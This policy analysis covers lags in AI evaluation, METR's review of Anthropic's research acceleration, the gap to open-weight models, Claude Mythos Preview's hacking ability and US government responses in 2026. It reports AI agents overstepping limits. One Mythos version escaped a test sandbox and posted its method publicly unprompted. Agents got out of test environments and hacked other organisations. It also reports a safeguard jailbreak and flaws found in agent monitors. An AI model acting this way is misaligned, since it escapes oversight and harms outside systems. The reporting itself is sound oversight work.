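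*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how benchmarks normally become saturated. People design a benchmark to distinguish between current models, developers improve their models until they can do nearly all of the tasks, and then people lose interest in it. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed some threshold, but not by how much, so it doesn't help in deciding whether a stricter rule is due.

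Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful for longer. Epoch AI built one around the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models took six months to go from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model still wins only 20 per cent of runs, compared with an estimated 85 per cent for top human players.

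Checking that a test is sound also takes time. In the same month, Epoch AI graded four benchmarks, verifying one and finding the other three flawed. It couldn't grade four more because too little information about them had been published.

### From a working model to a published result

Testers seldom have long with a new model before its public release. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, so a tester who got it with the partners had 13 days. That is enough time for many automated hacking tests, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in Boston. The results of that trial came out about half a year after the participants had finished.

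Longer testing before release would help with this, but a model can do harm before it is released. METR argued this in January 2025, calling pre-deployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and its developer may already be using it to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The company attributes its faster work to giving AI a growing share of its AI development work. People who judge progress by product launches don't see any of this until later.

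Outside reviews take months too, as four dated cases show.

| What outsiders were waiting for | Waiting began | Result published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with novices | Summer 2025 | February 2026 | About 6 months |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 10 to 14 weeks |
| METR tasks long enough for the best models | May 2026 | 20 November 2026 | About 6 months |
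| METR's review of the research risks from Anthropic's mid-July models | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 16 weeks |

The May review illustrates the problem with such a delay. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the evidence for it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured partly by its own tests and partly because, in the months after release, there was no public report that the model had automated an important field. That second piece of evidence could not have been available before the release. By the time of the review, Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover.

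At the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best models also doubles in about sixteen weeks. The July models could therefore have been a full doubling behind the newest ones by the time people read the review.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published that review alongside a much larger study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

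*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected, including scores for unreleased models. METR neither asked for nor received permission to use those models itself. It could place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the public ones by using the day most employees got access.

The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 to October 2025.

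| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's pace has hardly increased at the low end of the range and has nearly tripled at the high end. METR had two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

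Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to work without a clear right answer.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if that figure were right, quick experiments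 could still fail or have to wait for computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic allowed METR to list the important redactions and show where its conclusions depended on them. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals.

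The public had also received a simpler account than METR in August. Anthropic's published risk report said the speed-up from AI was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference matters because a doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The public learned about three months late how close the private estimate was to that threshold.

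Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the redacted public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, four days before the company declared that it had.

### What other companies report

Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one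 of the laboratory's leaders, had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The situation may have changed in those few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have had a looser standard in mind than the October analysis. OpenAI's statements suggest the opposite of Google's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a doubling consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. The companies may be advancing at different speeds, but they also choose their own measures. A government that wants to know whether the whole industry is accelerating cannot average a share of code, a staff poll and a capability index, so it would need someone to apply the same method at each company.

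### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions, and METR may disclose that Anthropic required them. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, and the company was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

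These terms are a real improvement on the old ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers saw little besides Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing from the review.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, and any such delay would add to the evaluation lag.

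People with inside access find problems that outsiders would miss. In three weeks, one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported similar results from a comparable three-week exercise at OpenAI.

Embedding mainly shortens the time until somebody not on the company's payroll knows about a problem. Officials may still have to wait for a public report that leaves out the best evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies do not yet make claims precise enough to verify. She wants evaluators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent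 and which were too friendly.

Her argument works well for evidence about safety practices but is harder to apply to research acceleration, where the most informative facts may also show others how to go faster. A regulator could avoid this problem by reading the redacted material in confidence, as Casper and colleagues propose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to set up such an arrangement, with companies disclosing evidence and government bodies checking it. It also says that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

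### How far open-weight models trail

The period for action ends when rivals catch up. Analysts usually measure the gap by taking an open-weight model's score and looking back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for 3 December and found that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

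Other estimates of the gap are mostly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two, one based on Epoch AI's general index and one on METR's task-length data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of more than half a year on hacking alone, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averaged 18 benchmarks.

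| Source and date | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open model | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 4 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |

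Dborin's title was partly a joke. On one popular index, open models' lag had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe the lag would disappear by then, because the average lag across all 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat. On that date, open models were still three months behind on Raschka's index.

The gap also grows every day until the next open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by early December. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open model on the hacking index, was in use by 21 August, so its gap at release must have been at least two months smaller than its gap in late October. The gap at release matters more to a regulator than the current one, because release makes the capability available to anyone. By Raschka's figures, the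 gap at release has ranged from roughly two to six months for several leading open models since 2024.

### A deadline for rules aimed at a few companies

Suppose a government decides that a certain hacking ability is too dangerous to sell without checks on the customer, and orders the three or four companies that have it to carry out those checks. The order works as long as nobody else offers the ability. Once an open model has it, a criminal can download that model and avoid the checks. The companies still pay for the checks, but the public gets much less protection.

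The time this leaves depends on both delays. In the example below, a company uses a model internally for two months (an invented figure) before releasing it. The authority learns of the danger either from a published review, four months after internal use begins, or from an embedded evaluator who reports directly to it after one month.

| Open model matches it after release | Time left after the published review | Time left after the direct report |
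|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 3 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months |

A government that needs six months to act would always be too late if it waited for the published review. If it acted on the direct report, it would be in time only if open models took six months to catch up. The top row is close to a real case, in which Moonshot published Kimi's weights one day before METR published its review of Anthropic's July models.

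National borders make the deadline harder to extend. An American law can bind Amazon, but the two open models closest to the frontier are Chinese. If only American developers held back their weights, anyone who wanted the best open model could still download Kimi, and the deadline would not change. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla.

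An open model that matches a leading model's score on a general index may not match its dangerous skills. The gap is longer in hacking, which suggests that open models catch up later where it matters more. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, the open ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks, so benchmarks may make them look closer than they are. A rule that no longer works for one generation of models also still applies to the next, but it has to be in force before each new capability spreads. This favours standing rules over a new law for every danger.

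### What could change the gap

Developers can catch up faster by copying the leaders. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, or work out what a leading company did and repeat it. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. Three eras give only two comparisons, which are too few to establish a trend. The halving is also compatible with Dborin's flat average, because rivals may copy each breakthrough faster while the leaders move on to the next.

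Mozilla's figures imply that open models are gaining on closed ones. The length of task open models can do was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But this estimate relies on the same kind of extrapolation that gave a predicted gap of zero for 3 December.

Faster research at the leading companies would instead widen the gap. Suppose open models start three months behind and keep to the old pace, while the closed frontier moves twice as fast. After a year, they would be seven and a half months behind. This assumes that AI speeds up research only at the leading companies, but open developers would probably benefit too, since they can use public models. Tighter controls on advanced chips or better protection against theft could also hold open developers back.

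A leading company can lengthen the gap by keeping its best model private, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models that reached the scores he compares at an earlier date, in which case the true gap is longer than he measured. A government can use the extra months to prepare a response if evaluators inside the company tell officials about the model. Officials who learn of it only at launch have lost that time, during which the company has been using the model to build its successor.

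## What warning there was of the cyber-capable models of 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to selected cyber defenders, because it was exceptionally good at breaking into software. The episode is unusually well documented, so we can work out how much warning people outside the company had and how accurate it was. The evidence includes dated measurements from before the announcement, tests by a government institute, and a public argument over whether the model was really a leap.

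Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the restricted release. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in such software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release this model generally, but hoped to sell similar ones once it could block the most dangerous uses. In October it opened its strongest models to qualifying security professionals, with three levels of access.

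### What people knew beforehand

Models had been getting better at hacking for years. AISI has tested their hacking ability since 2023, and in the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete tasks meant for beginners. The clearest public measurement came in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real pace might be faster, and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

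In February 2026 AISI recalculated the doubling time and got 4.7 months. It kept this estimate internal until 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

Starting from a time horizon of one hour in mid-2025, models needed three doublings to reach eight hours. At the published rate of eight months per doubling, that would have taken until mid-2027, and at the unpublished rate of 4.7 months, until around September 2026. But Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed every task of eight hours or more that AISI had. The comparison is rough, because success on a few long tasks is not a measured time horizon. Still, a forecast based on the published rate would have put this more than a year too late, and one based on the unpublished rate about five months too late.

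| Date | What became known | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hacking time horizon doubles every 8 months | AISI |
| 18 December 2025 | The same estimate | The public |
| February 2026 | Time horizon doubles every 4.7 months | AISI |
| 24 February 2026 | An early version of Mythos Preview is ready for use | Anthropic's staff |
| 26 March 2026 | The model exists | The public, through a leak |
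| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic's findings on how well the model can break into major software | The public |
| 13 May 2026 | The 4.7-month estimate, and stronger results for a later version | The public |
| 22 May 2026 | Results on new, harder tests | The public |

### How AISI measures a hacking time horizon

Each of AISI's tasks asks a model to find and use a weakness in an isolated practice system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then follows much the same method as METR, but its main figure is the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

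The method stops working when models become too good for the tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Even under AISI's token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI had also tested by mid-May, solved five of the six. AISI could therefore tell that both models were well above its trend, but could not measure how far above it they were.

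The trend before these two models looks more reliable. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. AISI also applied the same 80 per cent standard to METR's separate software tasks and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. It would not say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one, since only later models could settle that.

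### Two versions of the same model

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's network simulations, requires a model to carry out a 32-step takeover of a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

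Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the other simulation, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview never completed it in the first round of tests. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

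About a month after the launch, AISI published results for a newer version, which completed the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 also completed the corporate simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure such an improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally good and split those nine successes by chance, the second would still lead by three or more about 18 per cent of the time. A score of zero is also weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that completes an attack one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

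However, other tests confirm that the later version was stronger. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the weaker version was an early internal snapshot, and Anthropic's partners received the stronger one on 7 April. So until mid-May, AISI's published results were for a weaker model than the one more than 50 organisations could already use. If a law had required a single test before release and the developer had submitted the early snapshot, the official finding would have been that the model could not complete the industrial attack. To prevent this, the law would have to specify which version the testers get and require another test when the developer changes the model.

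### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one scale, much as its general index does for all subjects, and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, which is one reason some people saw no leap.

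A seven-month lead means the trend predicted a model this good for about November 2026. The interval is wide, partly because the trend covers little more than a year, but even at its low end the model came three months early.

Many of the older tests had also become too easy, which added to the confusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved every challenge on one well-known hacking benchmark in every attempt. Anthropic also tested the model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure the model when Anthropic announced it. Academic researchers published two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, over the following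 weeks.

The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 depends greatly on what the tests count.

| Measurement | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 67%, later revised to 74% | 83% |
| Corporate simulation: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Corporate simulation: full completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
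| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview was moderately better at reproducing flaws and at getting through the steps of an attack, but it produced working exploits at least ten times as often. This resembles the 30-step task described earlier, where a modest improvement on each step makes finishing the whole task much more likely. An analyst following only CyberGym would have had little reason to expect the jump in exploits.

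The Firefox result is less dramatic than its 181 successes make it look. The test left out some of the browser's main defences, and when Anthropic turned it into a formal evaluation, almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since repaired. But Mythos Preview still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two flaws.

Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, and the company ran its own models on both of the new academic tests. The researchers who built ExploitBench checked the results, and AISI's simulations support them, so the evidence for a large improvement does not come from Anthropic alone. But much of Epoch AI's seven-month figure comes from tests that nobody could have run before the announcement, so in early April a careful outsider with every public benchmark could not have measured the size of the improvement.

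### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI judged these skills separately and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. It was much less sure that the model was a major advance in finding flaws.

According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder than before, helped by Anthropic's $100 million in credits, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much searching. AISLE, a start-up that sells security software, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

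The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, published the result of a Mythos Preview scan on his blog (collected with daniel.haxx.se, *curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). The scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Older AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", though he added that it might do better on other software.

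Curl was a hard test because it is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, and older tools had already removed its easier flaws. The scan also missed some flaws. By late May, curl had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and the Mythos Preview scan had found only one of them. Most outside researchers who report flaws to curl now use AI, and Stenberg says the surge in good reports began around March, before Anthropic had announced anything. The ability to find flaws had already spread by then, and software maintainers noticed this without needing a benchmark.

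Later results support much the same conclusion about curl. In November an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in the program, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg is not certain which model the service uses.

The curl results support the view that Anthropic's announcement exaggerated how new the model's skill at finding flaws was. They offer little evidence about its skill at writing exploits, since the maintainers wanted to fix flaws and had no need to exploit them. A model that can write a working exploit can also use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders hours of checking. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier tools. For attackers, writing the exploit was usually harder than finding the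 flaw, and as of February 2026 models could still barely do it.

### Whether Anthropic trained the model to hack

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Anthropic, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they did not explicitly train the model for hacking, and that its skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. No outsider can check this against the training data, but it fits the model's results in other subjects and the speed with which OpenAI produced something comparable. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* concluded that every other laboratory was pursuing the same general improvements and might soon have similar models.

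A government would therefore have had to test every strong general-purpose model for hacking ability, including those their developers intended for other uses, because looking for a company with a hacking project would not have given it a warning.

Outsiders would have found the improvements hard to foresee. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as they had earlier, depending on where the earlier period ends. The company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, made without much help from AI. It withheld the details because the research was sensitive. If this account is right, much of the improvement came from discoveries that no outside forecaster knew about or could have inferred by extrapolating public scores.

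### When the company knew

Signs during training suggested that Mythos would be very capable in general. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got the first version on 24 February. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Nicholas Carlini, who tests how hackers could misuse the company's models, tried it that month and was staggered by it.

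In March Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. This was accurate, but it was already out of date as a guide to the frontier, because Anthropic was using a much stronger model internally. The public learned of that model by accident on 26 March, when a badly configured website exposed draft posts about it (Robo Rhythms, *Anthropic Built an AI They’re Afraid to Ship. That Should Concern You*). The official announcement followed 12 days later. Anthropic's staff had the model for six weeks before the company told the public what it could do.

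Some outsiders knew about the model before it was announced. Government organisations and other testers had examined snapshots of it, and several partners had been using it for weeks. Anthropic also mentions discussions with US officials but does not say when they began.

Even Anthropic, the developer, was partly unprepared. Early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task. A tester asked one version to break out of a closed test environment, and it succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. Its automated tests did not reproduce the long working sessions on networked computers in which these problems arose.

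### A foreseeable direction and a missed date

Supporters of waiting can point to much of this history. AISI had published the trend, and Ball had expected frightening hacking ability in late 2025 or early 2026, which was nearly right. The developer recognised the danger, announced it and gave defenders the model first. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 reached the market without causing a catastrophe.

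Yet the most important precaution, withholding the model, was voluntary. According to a footnote in Anthropic's system card, the company's safety policy did not require this precaution. In the same document, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low. A less patient company, or one that needed revenue more urgently, could have made the same assessment and put the model on sale.

Defenders also had only a short head start. Carlini and colleagues reported that over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, partly because people had to check the reports before sending them to the programs' maintainers. By mid-May, GPT-5.5 had matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's corporate simulation. Later that month, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to become widely available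 within 6 to 12 months.

The length of the warning depends on which sign a government would have accepted. The trend published in December came almost four months before the announcement, but it suggested that the danger was much further off. Mythos Preview's first internal tests, six weeks before the announcement, were far more informative, but few people outside Anthropic knew about them. Neither would have left time for ordinary legislation. A legislature that needs a year to bring a law into force would have had to start in April 2025 to have one in place by 7 April 2026. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73 per cent of the time.

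## How quickly governments have acted on AI evidence

Dean Ball predicted in 2024 that governments would act once someone had shown them a danger. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 tested that prediction, and American officials began to respond within a month. By early December they had made testing agreements with developers, issued an executive order, forced two models off the market for about two weeks and persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and most of the companies' commitments were voluntary.

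### Eight weeks to an executive order

The federal government had dropped its earlier testing rule before the warning came. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, his administration then resisted anything it thought might slow innovation, until Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed its view.

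The first response came on 5 May, four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. Fifteen months earlier, Trump had ended a duty for developers to report to the government.

An executive order took longer because the industry objected. Trump planned to sign a broad version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower order on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement. The objections delayed the order by only 12 days, and their main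 effect was to weaken it.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model as "covered". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

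This review is voluntary and limited in scope. It can last at most 30 days, which is too short for a laboratory trial with novices. Officials designed the framework for the danger they had just seen, so only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The government finished the framework on time. The law firm Morrison Foerster calculated the deadline as 1 August in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the framework was ready when AI companies came to the White House on 4 August. The government kept its contents private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

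The rest of the order dealt mostly with defence against hackers. Within 30 days, agencies had to start strengthening the government's own computers and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Later in June, the federal cybersecurity agency gave civilian departments 72 hours to fix the most dangerous flaws. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists four conditions for this deadline: outsiders can reach the flaw from the internet, attackers are already exploiting it, they can automate the attack, and a successful attack would give them control of the system.

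The 72-hour rule is good evidence for Ball's view that a government can respond sensibly once it knows the danger. It was binding, quick and aimed at the harm that Mythos Preview had made more likely. It was also unusually easy to adopt, because the executive was directing its own departments.

### Two weeks of export controls

In mid-June the administration also restricted a developer against its will, in the Fable episode that Ball criticised. According to Lau and colleagues, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the Treasury secretary that someone could get around the safeguards on Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawal, and the administration imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American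 ones in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, a standard that security experts thought might be impossible to meet. On 26 June, officials allowed about 100 vetted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. They lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak.

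This was the fastest binding action against a developer on record in the United States, and it needed no new law. It shows that Washington can act even when a company refuses. But officials learned of the problem from the head of another technology company, because the testing framework was still being designed. If the jailbreak was as minor as Amodei maintained, the episode was a false alarm. One customer sued the government over the harm to its developers in Canada.

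At the end of June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the White House had vetted. OpenAI had not planned to do this but agreed at the government's request. No law required it to, but Anthropic had just lost two products, which gave OpenAI good reason to cooperate.

| Date (2026) | Federal action | Time since Mythos Preview's announcement | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
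| 5 May | Agreements on access to unreleased models | 28 days | No |
| 2 June | Executive order | 56 days | No |
| Mid-June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | About 10 weeks | Yes, on one company |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | 84 days | No longer |
| 4 August | Voluntary testing framework ready | 119 days | No |
| 29 September | White House accord | 175 days | No |
| 3 December | First deadlines under the accord | 240 days | No |

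These intervals would be longer if counted from an earlier sign. AISI published its trend in AI hacking ability on 18 December 2025, 138 days before the first of these measures. The US government responded to the announcement of a particular model rather than to the earlier trend.

### Agents that left their test environments

A second warning came over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems. By 6 August, Nolan's newsletter was covering OpenAI's account of how its agents had coordinated in one incident, along with reports of further hacks. Amodei considered the damage from one attack minimal, but the evidence of danger this time came from break-ins to real systems rather than a test score.

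*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, part of the delay came from OpenAI rather than government, because officials couldn't respond to warnings that stayed inside the company.

The June order offered little protection against these incidents, since its voluntary review happens when a developer is preparing to release a model. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups wanted mandatory independent audits and government safety standards, and argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without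 them.

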